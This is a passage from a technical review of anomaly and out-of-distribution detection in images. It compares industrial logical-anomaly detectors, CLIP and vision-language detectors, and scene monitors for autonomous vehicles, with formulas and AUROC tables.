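The figures for LOCO combine structural and logical anomalies, so they don't show how well either detector finds logical anomalies alone. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports the two kinds separately for several older detectors, and logical anomalies are not always harder to detect. SPADE, a predecessor of PatchCore, has an AUROC of 70.9% on logical anomalies and 66.8% on structural ones. According to Roth and colleagues, SPADE detects anomalous images from the last layer's features, averaged over the whole image, so its results are consistent with the idea that averages help with counts but are poor at finding small defects.

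### From patches to parts

Detectors designed for logical anomalies usually first divide the image into parts. CSAD, from 2024, does this without manual labels and then compares how many patches belong to each kind of part. For example, if a breakfast box should contain two oranges, each covering 8% of the image, a missing orange reduces the share of orange patches from 16% to 8%. This drop is easy to detect even though the remaining orange is flawless. SALAD, from 2025, also learns what normal arrangements look like by training on artificial anomalies.

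Such detectors often lose some ability to find small surface defects. Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, attribute this to the branch that judges the whole image, which discards the details and positions of the parts. Their system gives each patch a label such as "orange" by comparing its features with short text descriptions of the parts. It then replaces each patch's features with the average for its part, producing a simplified image that keeps the arrangement but not the texture.

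During training, LogiCo deletes, duplicates, replaces or partly erases parts in this simplified image, and a network learns to restore the features of the normal image. At test time, a large difference between the restored and the actual features indicates a wrong arrangement. A second network reconstructs fine detail to find scratches and similar defects, and a third detects wrong counts in the map of parts. LogiCo standardises the three resulting anomaly maps and takes the largest value as the image score.

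Here are some of the AUROC figures from their comparison. Dinomaly is a recent detector for structural anomalies.

| Detector | MVTec AD | LOCO, both kinds of anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1% | 75.6% |
| Dinomaly | 99.6% | 83.4% |
| CSAD | 95.8% | 92.9% |
| SALAD | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| LogiCo | 99.6% | 96.3% |

LogiCo scored highest on LOCO among the nine detectors compared and tied for highest on MVTec AD. MVTec AD leaves little room for improvement, as Damm and colleagues cite an earlier result of 99.8% on it. Because CSAD and SALAD concentrate on arrangement, they beat Dinomaly by more than nine points on LOCO but trail it on MVTec AD.

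### Measuring parts and checking rules

A screw bag can contain the right number of screws and still be wrong because one is too long. *SGDB* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recognizes parts and measures them separately. One component identifies and counts the objects, and another measures their positions and lengths. The system then matches each measurement to an object of the same class at nearly the same place.

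Engineers write the rules about counts by hand. For continuous measurements such as length, the system learns an allowed range from L to U using normal images. If a measurement is m, its deviation is

r = max{0, L − m, m − U} / b,

where b sets the scale. In one test image, the allowed length of a screw was 196 to 363 pixels, but the system measured 428 pixels. The screw was therefore 65 pixels too long.

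To make different rules comparable, SGDB asks how rare a deviation is among n normal images. If k of them deviate at least as much, the rule gets the score

z = −log((k + 1) / (n + 1)),

plus an extra amount if the deviation exceeds the largest one seen in normal images. If none of 99 normal images deviates as much, for example, the first term is log 100 ≈ 4.6. The score of the image is the largest z plus 1% of the sum of all the z values. An alarm goes off if this exceeds a threshold that about 95% of a separate set of normal images stay below. The long screw had a score of 6.13 against a threshold of 4.43, and the system could name the screw's length as the reason for the alarm.

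The next table gives AUROC for LOCO's logical anomalies alone. ComAD is an older detector that measures properties of parts, and Qwen3-VL-8B is a fairly small vision-language model.

| Detector | Juice bottles | Screw bags | Average of five products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGDB | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| SALAD | 99.8% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| LogiCo | 99.2% | 84.2% | 94.5% |
| ComAD | 88.0% | 79.2% | 86.8% |
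| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.3% | 55.3% | 74.2% |

SGDB's advantage is largest for screw bags, where length matters. When the component that recognises the screws also estimated their geometry, AUROC for screw bags was only 85.0%. A system can evidently recognise a screw without measuring it accurately enough to apply the rule.

The comparison favours SGDB in several ways. SGDB was trained with part labels for all 1,330 normal images used to fit and adjust it, while ComAD used no such labels on LOCO. Ji and colleagues also inspected the public test sets during development. The 1.8-point lead over SALAD is therefore weak evidence that SGDB would do better on a new product. The test also left out structural anomalies, and a rule about the number and length of screws would not detect rust on a screw.

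VID-AD, a newer dataset, tests whether such systems still work when the camera conditions change. It has ten inspection tasks, each under five conditions, including blur. A count should stay correct when the image is slightly blurred, so a good detector has to ignore the sensory change and still detect the logical anomaly. SGDB reached 93.6% on this dataset and Qwen3-VL-8B 88.4%, compared with 70.4% for LogiCo and 69.7% for SALAD. The tasks differ from those in LOCO, so the change in camera conditions may explain only part of the decline.

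Thresholds also carried over less well than rankings. SGDB raised false alarms on 1.4% of normal images in LOCO but 11.4% in VID-AD. One anomalous VID-AD image of cookies passed all nine of the system's checks and scored zero.

*EviRef* (2026) needs no task-specific training and much less preparation. It compares each kind of evidence, such as the number of parts, with a separate memory built from about 20 normal images per task. Of the methods compared, it had the highest average AUROC under every camera condition in VID-AD, and its results varied little between conditions.

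### Learning a rule without seeing it broken

Hand-written rules are easy to apply if the system recognises every part reliably. When recognition is uncertain, training a network to judge whether an image satisfies a rule may work better. But normal images contain no violations, so a network trained only on these images can learn to answer "satisfied" every time.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, address this with a method called chimera training. For the rule "if A is present, B is present", only A without B is a violation. To create an example, they take features from an image that contains A and features from another that lacks B, and put them in the network's places for A and B respectively. By the rule, the correct answer for this combination is "violated", although neither image breaks the rule. The method doesn't have to generate a realistic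 anomalous picture.

They tested it on simulated videos of colliding objects (CLEVRER), photographs (OpenImages) and everyday videos (VidOR). The simplest alternative treats the presence of A and the presence of B as independent. If the estimated probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, the probability of a violation is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The table gives the average AUROC over the rules for each dataset.

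| Dataset | Independent probabilities | Training on normal images only | Chimera training, one network per rule | Chimera training, one network per logical operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 75.0% | 50.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| OpenImages | 82.1% | 50.0% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| VidOR | 49.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 72.4% |

The network learned nothing useful unless it was trained on artificial violations. A single network trained on them did almost as well as a more elaborate system that follows the structure of the rule, so the gain comes mainly from the training examples. The assumption of independence isn't always harmful. It gave an AUROC of 99.95% on still images of simple coloured shapes, where the presence of one object does little to predict the presence of another.

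Some of these rules define anomalies only in a narrow sense. One rule for OpenImages requires every picture with a land vehicle to contain both a bicycle and a car. A photograph of a lone bus breaks this rule, though few people would call it abnormal. Ascárate and colleagues warn that rules derived from data can reflect accidental correlations.

The experiments on chimera training did not include industrial images, which pose a particular difficulty. If every normal picture shows a bottle with a label, the method has no image without a label from which to build a violation. It would need pictures from other stages of production or from other products. LogiCo avoids this problem by deleting parts artificially, but it has to imitate the kinds of mistake that might occur.

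### What text prompts contribute

Many recent defect detectors compare image patches with descriptions such as "a flawless bottle" and "a damaged bottle". In a zero-shot detector, which uses no example images of the product, these descriptions directly determine the score. Damm and colleagues list an AUROC of 91.8% on MVTec AD for WinCLIP, a zero-shot detector based on CLIP. AnomalyDINO uses no text and reaches 96.6%, but it needs one normal image of each product.

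The words matter much less once a detector has been trained. Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, examined detectors that keep the two text vectors fixed and train an adapter to transform the image features. With a_N for the normal description, a_A for the abnormal one and u for the adapted features of a patch, the probability of a defect is

p = σ(τ u · (a_A − a_N)),

where σ is the logistic function and τ is a constant. Only the difference between the two text vectors affects the result. If both vectors rotate to a new direction, training can rotate the image features in the same way, which leaves every probability unchanged. The meaning of the words therefore makes no difference to what the detector can learn.

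The length of the difference still matters because the adapter's output has a fixed length and can't compensate for it. For two text vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity ρ, the difference has length √(2 − 2ρ). Normal and abnormal descriptions are often very similar. With ρ = 0.986, the length is 0.17, compared with 1.41 for two perpendicular vectors.

Basaran and colleagues tested this on seven medical datasets by replacing the descriptions with random vectors of the same similarity. The average difference in AUROC was only about 0.2 percentage points. In MVFA, a more complex detector, correct descriptions gave an AUROC of 94.8% and matching random vectors gave 93.9%. Unadjusted perpendicular vectors reduced AUROC to 73.7%, and correcting their scale restored it to 94.5%.

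The industrial tests used one adapter for all the products in a dataset, so the angles between the text vectors of different products also matter, since a single rotation can't correct each product separately. The original vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction. When Basaran and colleagues rotated each vector independently, which removed its meaning but spread the vectors apart, AUROC rose from 96.2% to 97.4% on MVTec AD and from 86.2% to 91.8% on VisA. They suspect that similar directions cause the products to interfere with each other during training, but they did not test this.

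Language can still be useful for inspection. *GenAU* (Zhou, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) uses it to identify the type of defect and explain the decision. The model generates a verbal answer and a map of the defect, and weights the two equally in its image score. It achieved the best image-level detection among CLIP-based zero-shot methods on VisA and on Real-IAD, another industrial dataset. However, it located defects less precisely than specialised detectors, and learning to explain its decisions made its detection and localisation measurably worse.

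Language models can also help before inspection. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) uses one to help create artificial anomalies for training. During inspection, an ordinary image classifier computes the anomaly score without any text.

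## Pretrained and vision-language models as detectors of unfamiliar content

The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks confused dogs with cats, because nothing in its training required it to separate them. Training on ImageNet does require this, because its 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, several kinds of cat and four kinds of fox. To label them correctly, a network needs features for the shape of ears and muzzles and the pattern of fur. An engineer can discard the network's 1,000 outputs and use its features for a task with only two classes, such as cats and dogs. The features of a fox should then differ from those of both classes, even if the engineer has no picture of a fox.

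### One normal class

In the one-class test, one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is normal and the other nine are anomalous. The detector learns only from images of the normal class. Researchers repeat the test with each class as the normal one and average the ten AUROC scores.

Before pretrained features became common, a standard method was Deep SVDD. It trains a network ψ to place all normal images close to a fixed point c, and its score is the squared distance from that point:

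S(x) = ‖ψ(x) − c‖²

Its average AUROC was 64.8%. Hojjati and colleagues list the same figure for kernel density estimation, a much older method that uses no neural network. Self-supervised methods, which make a training task out of unlabelled images, did far better. One of them trains a network to predict how normal images have been rotated and shifted. The network should make more mistakes on objects it has never seen. This method's average AUROC was 90.1%.

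Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) then showed in *PANDA* that a simpler detector could beat both. They used an unchanged ResNet trained on ImageNet and measured the average distance from a test image's features to those of the nearest normal images. The table gives their AUROC figures. In the second row, either cats or dogs are normal and the other animal is the anomaly.

| Test set | Deep SVDD | Rotation prediction | Pretrained features | Pretrained features, adapted |
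|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 90.1% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 50.5% | 86.0% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Aerial photographs | 70.0% | 73.3% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| 200 species of bird | 60.8% | 64.4% | 95.3% | – |
| MVTec AD | 77.9% | 65.5% | 86.5% | – |

The advantage is largest for birds, where each class has only about 30 training images, which are too few to learn good features without pretraining but enough to compare a new image with. The result for MVTec AD is well below PatchCore's, probably because features of the whole image contain little information about a small scratch.

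Better features can make a detector worse. When Reiss and colleagues initialized the rotation-prediction method with pretrained weights, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. The network's accuracy at predicting the rotation of anomalous images rose from 51.6% to 61.3%, while its accuracy on normal images fell slightly. A network trained only on deer may use antlers to tell which way is up, which fails for horses, but a pretrained network can use the position of the sky, which works for both.

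The last column of the table shows what happens when training continues on the normal images, using the Deep SVDD distance as the loss. This carries a risk called collapse. The loss is lowest if the network maps every possible image to c, but then normal images and anomalies all get the same score. Reiss and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for ImageNet:

L = Σ_x ‖ψ(x) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

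Here θ_i is a network weight and θ_i⁰ is its pretrained value. F_i is the average squared gradient of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight, so it is large for weights where a small change would greatly worsen performance on ImageNet.

Hojjati and colleagues list a later method that reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10. It adapts the features so that those of altered copies of the same image move closer together and those of different images move apart. They also found that success at detecting unfamiliar objects doesn't carry over to detecting surface defects. Methods that predict rotations did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on MVTec AD, where methods that train on pixel-level changes worked better.

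### When nine classes are normal

A detector can do well on the one-class test without recognising objects. If ships are the normal class, for example, it can look for water, which most normal pictures contain and most anomalies don't. Such cues are less useful in Ahmed and Courville's test, which makes nine classes normal and holds out the tenth. *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Deecke, Ruff and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearest neighbours on unchanged pretrained features score 71.7% on this test, compared with 92.5% on the one-class test.

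Their own detector starts from ImageNet weights θ₀ and learns to separate normal images from outliers, while a penalty keeps the weights θ close to their starting values:

L = L_normal + L_outliers + α‖θ − θ₀‖²

With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, AUROC rose to 95.1% and average precision to 74.6%. The best earlier average precision was 41.6%. Deecke and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. With outliers but no pretraining, average precision was 60.3%. Adding pretraining without the penalty raised it to only 64.9%, so most of the benefit of pretraining depends on preserving what the network has learned.

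The choice of outliers matters at least as much. In the one-class test, the same detector scored 99.1% when the outliers came from CIFAR-100, which is very similar in style to CIFAR-10, but only 79.8% when they were house numbers.

### Changing colour, shape and size separately

Natural photographs rarely differ in only one respect, so Deecke and colleagues used MPI3D, a collection of photographs of a robot arm holding an object, in which each property varies independently. They treated a small red cone as normal and objects that differed from it in colour, shape or size as anomalies. The table gives AUROC figures for four detectors that had the same network design and started from the same ImageNet weights.

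| Change to the red cone | No outliers | Outliers, no penalty | Outliers, fixed weights with small corrections | Outliers, penalty on changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue instead of red | 11.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cube instead of cone | 12.3% | 58.1% | 70.5% | 98.6% |
| Large instead of small | 9.9% | 17.7% | 43.8% | 88.1% |

With pretrained weights but no outliers to train on, the detector scored far below 50%, so it ranked the changed objects as more normal than the red cone. The outliers included white, green, brown and olive objects but no blue ones. The network could learn from these that anything other than red was abnormal, which made the blue cone easy to detect. The network detected changes of shape and size reliably only when the penalty preserved the pretrained features.

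Deecke and colleagues call all three changes semantic, but a change of colour is low-level if the task is to recognise cones. They ran a second test on that assumption, in which detectors should accept cones of any colour and flag cubes of any colour as anomalies. They began with only red objects in the normal training images, then added other colours one by one. The detector with preserved features handled unfamiliar colours better than the other two, especially when training had covered few colours.

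The two tests require opposite answers for a blue cone. In the first, the network learned from the outliers that colour mattered. The outliers in the second test included other shapes but no additional colours. Pretraining gives a detector features for both colour and shape, but the normal images and the outliers determine which it uses.

### Matching images with class names

CLIP makes it possible to build a detector without any training images, because its image encoder and text encoder give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, use this in a zero-shot detector called maximum concept matching (MCM). It works in four steps:

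1. The text encoder turns each known class name into a vector, using a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat".
2. The image encoder turns the test image into a vector.
3. The detector computes the cosine similarity s_i between the image and each of the K names.
4. It applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the highest probability.

With the sign reversed so that high values mark anomalies, the score is

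S(x) = −max_i exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax magnifies differences, and Ming and colleagues mostly set it to 1. The following example for the shelter uses invented similarities.

| Photograph | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.515 |
| fox | 0.24 | 0.235 | 0.501 |
| airplane | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.515 |

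The fox matches both names about equally well, so its highest probability is close to one half and the detector ranks it as more anomalous than the cat. The probabilities differ very little, but that doesn't matter because the detector only compares them with a threshold.

The airplane matches both names poorly, yet it gets the same score as the cat. As with MSP, the score depends only on the gap between the two similarities, which is 0.06 for both images. Ming and colleagues assume that such cases are rare, since unfamiliar images tend to be almost equally similar to all the known names. Using the highest similarity without a softmax would detect this airplane, but on ImageNet it lowers the average AUROC over four test sets from 90.8% to 83.6%. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, both versions exceed 99%.

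A larger CLIP model raised the ImageNet figure to 91.5%, above the 89.0% of a large vision transformer fine-tuned for the task. However, a linear classifier trained on the same CLIP features reached 93.5% with its energy score. Using only the class names therefore removes the need to collect training data, but it leaves some of the information in the features unused.

Ming and colleagues also tested anomalies that share a background with normal images. The normal images were birds, many on water, and the anomalies were things like boats on water. MCM reached 98.4%. A classifier trained on the bird images with CLIP's features reached only 91.0% with MSP, probably because it had learned to associate water with certain birds. The Mahalanobis distance reached 99.6%, so language was not essential for ignoring the background.

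The wording of the sentences can also make a detector more tolerant of low-level changes. Ming and colleagues averaged the text vectors of five sentences for each class, including "a blurry photo of a cat". With the larger model on ImageNet, this reduced the share of anomalies that pass as normal from 38.2% to 35.2%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images.

### Adding names for other things

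MCM compares an image only with the names of the known classes. NegLabel, a 2024 detector, adds thousands of other words from the dictionary database WordNet and measures how much of the softmax probability goes to the known names. Suppose "fox" is among the added words, and the fox photograph has a similarity of 0.29 to it. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, "cat" and "dog" together receive only about 1% of the probability. If the cat photograph has a similarity of 0.22 to "fox", the known names receive more than 99%.

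The added words can also help a detector accept familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests detectors using renditions and other altered images of ImageNet classes as the normal data. MCM became much worse in this test, and NegLabel did considerably better than MCM. A painted cat may match "a photo of a cat" less well than a photograph does, but it still matches "cat" better than "teapot".

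NegLabel chooses words that differ most from the names of the known classes, so it might leave out "fox" because foxes are too similar to dogs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) addresses this with a language model that lists close relatives of every known class. Combining this list with the WordNet words worked better than either list alone on several datasets, especially NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also tests detectors that are given the exact labels of its anomalies, which a real user would have to guess. With these 522 labels, the detectors missed 13.8% of the anomalies on average, and five of the models missed fewer than 10%. The features of current vision-language models thus contain most of the information needed to find these anomalies.

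### No detector wins everywhere

Most tests of CLIP-based detectors use ImageNet as the normal data. On the usual four test sets, *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 92.6% for a CLIP detector that used the names of known and unknown classes, and 87.8% for the best detector that used images alone. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results hold for other data by running seven detectors on 17 sets of normal data. Each detector had a miss rate above 80% on at least one set.

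Their explanation starts from the weakness in the airplane example. When the temperature is high compared with the differences between similarities, the highest probability is approximately

1/K + (max_i s_i − mean_i s_i) / (Kτ).

For the cat, this gives 0.5 + 0.03/2 = 0.515, as in the table. MCM therefore measures what De la Jara and colleagues call sharpness, or how far the best match stands out from the rest. The highest similarity alone measures the level of that match. MCM works better on ImageNet, but on a dataset of 200 bird species it missed 23% of anomalies, while the highest similarity missed 2%. On satellite images and line drawings, no name stands out clearly even for normal images, and MCM performed close to chance.

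The words NegLabel added overlapped by about 90% regardless of what the normal data were. Compared with MCM, NegLabel reduced the miss rate by 13.1 points on ImageNet but increased it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits.

De la Jara and colleagues propose a guard that converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among normal images and uses the lowest of the three. If the airplane's MCM score is typical of normal images but its level is lower than that of 99% of them, the guard assigns it to the first percentile and flags it. The guard reduced MCM's average miss rate over five sets of normal data from 42.6% to 30.5%.

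On ImageNet, the improvement was smaller, from 60.0% to 53.9%. The best detector was CSP, which uses an expanded set of WordNet descriptions and had a miss rate of 41.5% and an AUROC of 87.4%. The guard made CSP slightly worse. MCM's AUROC in this comparison was 81.9%, well below the 90.8% that Ming and colleagues reported, largely because the newer test also includes near-OOD images.

### Combining CLIP with a trained classifier

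*COOkeD* averages the class probabilities of three models: an ordinary classifier trained on the user's data, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features, and zero-shot CLIP. Its score is the entropy of the average, so an image looks anomalous if the models are unsure or disagree. The table compares its AUROC with that of the two zero-shot detectors, using the same medium-sized CLIP model for all three.

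| Normal data | Anomalies | MCM | NegLabel | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | near-OOD | 68.9% | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet | far-OOD | 91.3% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | 73.6% | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| Satellite images | near-OOD | 71.9% | 65.9% | 92.5% |
| Textures | near-OOD | 61.8% | 55.0% | 79.4% |

COOkeD's lead is greatest on images unlike most of CLIP's training images, such as satellite images and textures, where training on the user's own data adds information that class names don't provide. NegLabel does worse than MCM on both kinds of image.

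On ImageNet, a larger CLIP model raised COOkeD's scores to 81.7% on near-OOD images and 95.2% on far-OOD images. SCALE, which adjusts the features of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and does not use CLIP, reached 81.4% and 96.5%. Broad pretraining is therefore not always necessary if the user already has a good classifier and more than a million labelled images.

When the normal images included renditions and artificial faults, the average AUROC fell from 88.5% to 75.4% for COOkeD with the larger model and from 88.9% to 76.8% for SCALE. COOkeD was better at classification, however, and labelled 74.3% of these normal images correctly, compared with 54.4% for the classifier that SCALE uses.

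### Has the model already seen the anomalies?

One could object that these detectors only recognise familiar things that the user has left off a list, rather than finding unfamiliar content.

Ming and colleagues answer with the task-based definition of OOD that Miyai and colleagues also use. The shelter's classifier will mislabel a fox no matter how many foxes were in CLIP's training data, so CLIP's ability to recognize foxes is a reason to use it as a detector.

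This reply explains which images the detector should flag, but not how well the detector will handle things that are rare or absent in its pretraining data. Tests with everyday objects may overstate how well it would handle a new kind of machine or a rare disease. The same concern applies to the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and tested on ImageNet-OOD.

Results are mixed on images that differ more from ordinary photographs. Reiss and colleagues tested ImageNet features on microscope images of white blood cells, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. The features reached an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 75.4% for the best method without pretraining, so they must do more than recognise known objects. Zero-shot CLIP, however, did poorly on textures and satellite images, which shows that good performance on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee good performance on other kinds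 of image.

### Language models that judge whole scenes

A scene can be dangerous for a self-driving car even if the car recognises every object in it. For example, a car may correctly recognise traffic lights being carried on a truck, but it should not obey them. Detecting this anomaly requires knowing what the objects are for and how they relate to each other.

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) used an object detector to turn the camera image into a written list of objects, and a language model to assess whether anything on the list could mislead the vehicle. They applied the monitor to simulated driving and to a robot that handles objects, and its outputs broadly agreed with human reasoning. The design's obvious weakness is that the language model cannot assess anything that the list leaves out or describes wrongly.

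Vision-language models process the image directly, so they don't need the written list. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) detects unfamiliar objects through several rounds of conversation with one, and reports consistent gains over CLIP-based detectors on far-OOD tests with birds, cars, food and pets. MCM had scored above 98% on all four, so these tests leave little room for improvement.

Speed also matters in a car. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that runs beside the car's main control system and checks the scene once or twice a second. If it finds an anomaly, it hands control to a backup system that brings the car to safety. The paper tests Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained for robotics. Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds per frame. Faster software and, in some versions,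 less precise weights reduced this to about half a second.

For comparison, Runwal and colleagues trained a pixel-level detector called FCDD to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and it reached an AUROC of 1.00. They attribute the perfect score to differences between the two image collections. The clean roads came from Cityscapes, which contains European street scenes, and the damaged ones from RDD2022, which covers several countries, so the cameras and locations differed as well as the road surface. The detector also raised false alarms on lane markings, which suggests that it had not learned to recognize damage.

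The vision-language model did not do well on the same kind of images. It flagged 806 of 1,715 damaged roads (47%) and 168 of 447 clean ones (38%). Its precision was 82.8%, only slightly above the 79% that random flagging would have given, because 79% of the test images showed damage. Cracks and potholes are closer to sensory anomalies than to the misleading traffic lights that motivated the monitor. Even these results required a long, detailed prompt, and with a minimal prompt the model gave no usable answers.

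A second test used short driving videos from practice material for the British driving test. The model received five frames from each five-second window and had to output "normal" or "anomaly". The table compares three versions of the model that store its weights with different precision.

| Weights | Time per window | Hazards missed | False alarms on normal windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 0.49 s | 15 of 66 (23%) | 84 of 180 (47%) |
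| 8-bit (INT8) | 0.79 s | 16 of 66 (24%) | 81 of 180 (45%) |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 0.44 s | 59 of 66 (89%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |

The 4-bit version was the fastest. It also had the highest accuracy, 68.7%, but only because it rarely raised an alarm and most windows were normal. It had worked about as well as the 8-bit version on single images, so a test on single images would not have revealed this failure.

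Real traffic contains far fewer hazards than these videos. If one window in a thousand contained a hazard and the error rates stayed the same, the 16-bit version would raise about 600 false alarms for every hazard it found. Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several alarms in a row before the backup system takes over. This would filter out isolated mistakes, but not a harmless scene that the model misjudges for several seconds.

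Vision-language models may also be least reliable in unfamiliar scenes. *OODBench* (2026) found that all the models it tested were much less accurate on its hardest OOD images than on in-distribution ones. On another of its OOD sets, LLaVA-NeXT-8B answered 47.1% of questions correctly and Qwen2-VL-7B answered 54.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may do better, but a car has to run its monitor within a second on its own hardware.

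Runwal and colleagues set two safety targets for the monitor. At least 80% of its alarms should be correct, and it should find at least 90% of hazards. They count the first target as met because 82.8% of its alarms on road photographs were correct, but on video only 38% of the 16-bit version's alarms were. The monitor missed the second target by 13 percentage points, and they conclude that it must not be a car's only safety layer.

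## Whether a low-level change should raise an alarm

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a familiar object that looks unfamiliar, such as a striped cat or a car at night. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), a few studies count all such images as normal, some count them all as OOD, and more recent ones treat them case by case.

### The reasons for each position

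Ahmed and Courville want models to withstand non-semantic changes, such as those caused by a different camera or image compression, and to flag only semantic ones. For example, they would want a self-driving car to flag a new kind of vehicle that moves differently from those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle in their benchmark, where a blurry image of a dog counts as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise the dog.

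The classifier may fail to do so, however. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should flag whatever the classifier gets wrong, for whatever reason. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an input x, and Ω(x) the correct one. The model's scope is then

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

and a perfect monitor flags exactly the inputs outside it. An image of a new class always lies outside the scope, because the classifier has no correct label to give. The two positions therefore disagree only about familiar classes.

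Guérin and colleagues illustrate the disagreement by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. A detector that flagged every picture at the mildest level would reject about four correct predictions for each error. One that accepted every picture at the strongest level would let through more errors than correct predictions. No brightness level clearly marks where OOD begins, and it is hard to say whether a dog in the brightest pictures is still recognisable.

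They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the true origin of each image, in 54 combinations of datasets and networks. Even when all the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the tests. The missed errors were all on normal images.

The problem would be worse outside a benchmark, where new classes are rarer. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 normal images and also receives 10,000 images of new classes, which it always gets wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags all the new-class images but misses the 500 misclassified normal images, which are 5% of the 10,500 errors. If only 100 images show new classes, it misses 500 of 600 errors, or 83%.

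Averly and Chao also hold that a detector should flag the inputs a particular model gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* summarises their 2023 comparison of five scores on both kinds of shift. No score was best in every case, but MSP did best overall, as it did in failure detection on ImageNet-OOD.

Defining the target this way doesn't make errors easier to recognise. Guérin and colleagues point out that monitors for errors and for OOD inputs both work by comparing new inputs with the training data. They suggest fitting the monitor only to training images that the classifier labels correctly. For a monitor that draws a box around the features of each class, this raised the share of errors detected from 75% to 77% and left precision unchanged at 68%.

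A correct prediction can also rest on poor evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an aircraft system's prediction if the network's internal features lack the content on which its final stage normally relies, even if the image looks valid and the output has a high confidence score. A perfect monitor, as Guérin and colleagues define it, would accept the same prediction if it were correct.

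In factory inspection, the low-level defect is itself the target. Ahmed and Courville's position allows for this, because they hold that the task determines which changes matter. They also note that detectors trained on a single kind of object usually have to find subtle variations of it.

### A car trained by day

Wang and colleagues describe a vision system that learned to recognise cars in daylight. They want one detector to flag new categories, such as a bicycle, and another to flag night driving, when the categories are familiar but performance will probably drop. The table applies three possible rules to a car with a similar system.

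| What the camera shows | Flag only new classes | Flag the classifier's errors | Flag any change from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle at night, correct label | accept | accept | flag |
| Known vehicle at night, wrong label | accept | flag | flag |
| Known vehicle by day, wrong label | accept | flag | accept |
| Unknown vehicle by day | flag | flag | flag |

A needless alarm in the first row might make the car slow down or hand control to the driver. If this happens all night, the car is of little use after dark, and the driver may learn to ignore the alarms. A missed error in the second or third row could make the car brake for no reason or fail to brake. If the car fails to flag the unknown vehicle, it may predict the vehicle's movements from those of the wrong class.

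The relative costs determine whether flagging everything at night is worthwhile. Let e be the classifier's error rate at night, and suppose that an alarm prevents the harm from an error. Flagging every image then costs less than flagging none if

cost of a missed error / cost of a needless alarm > (1 − e) / e.

With an error rate of 20%, raising an alarm for every changed input is better than raising none only if a missed error is more than four times as harmful as a needless alarm. With an error rate of 5%, it has to be more than 19 times as harmful. A detector that could pick out the errors would do better than either policy, but Yang and colleagues found with ImageNet-OOD that current scores do this imperfectly.

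### Counting changed appearances as normal

Full-spectrum OOD detection, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022 with three benchmarks, tests whether a detector meets Ahmed and Courville's aim. It counts ordinary images and images of known classes with a changed appearance as normal, and images of new classes as anomalies. In one benchmark, a classifier trained on handwritten digits has to accept house numbers but reject images of letters and clothing whose backgrounds resemble those of the handwritten digits. The energy score failed this test, accepting nearly everything.

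In another benchmark, the training images are chest X-rays from a single source. X-rays from other hospitals count as normal because a diagnostic system should work with more than one machine, while bone X-rays and CT scans count as near-OOD. But the X-rays from the other hospitals all show COVID-19, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector would accept a healthy patient's scan from an unfamiliar machine.

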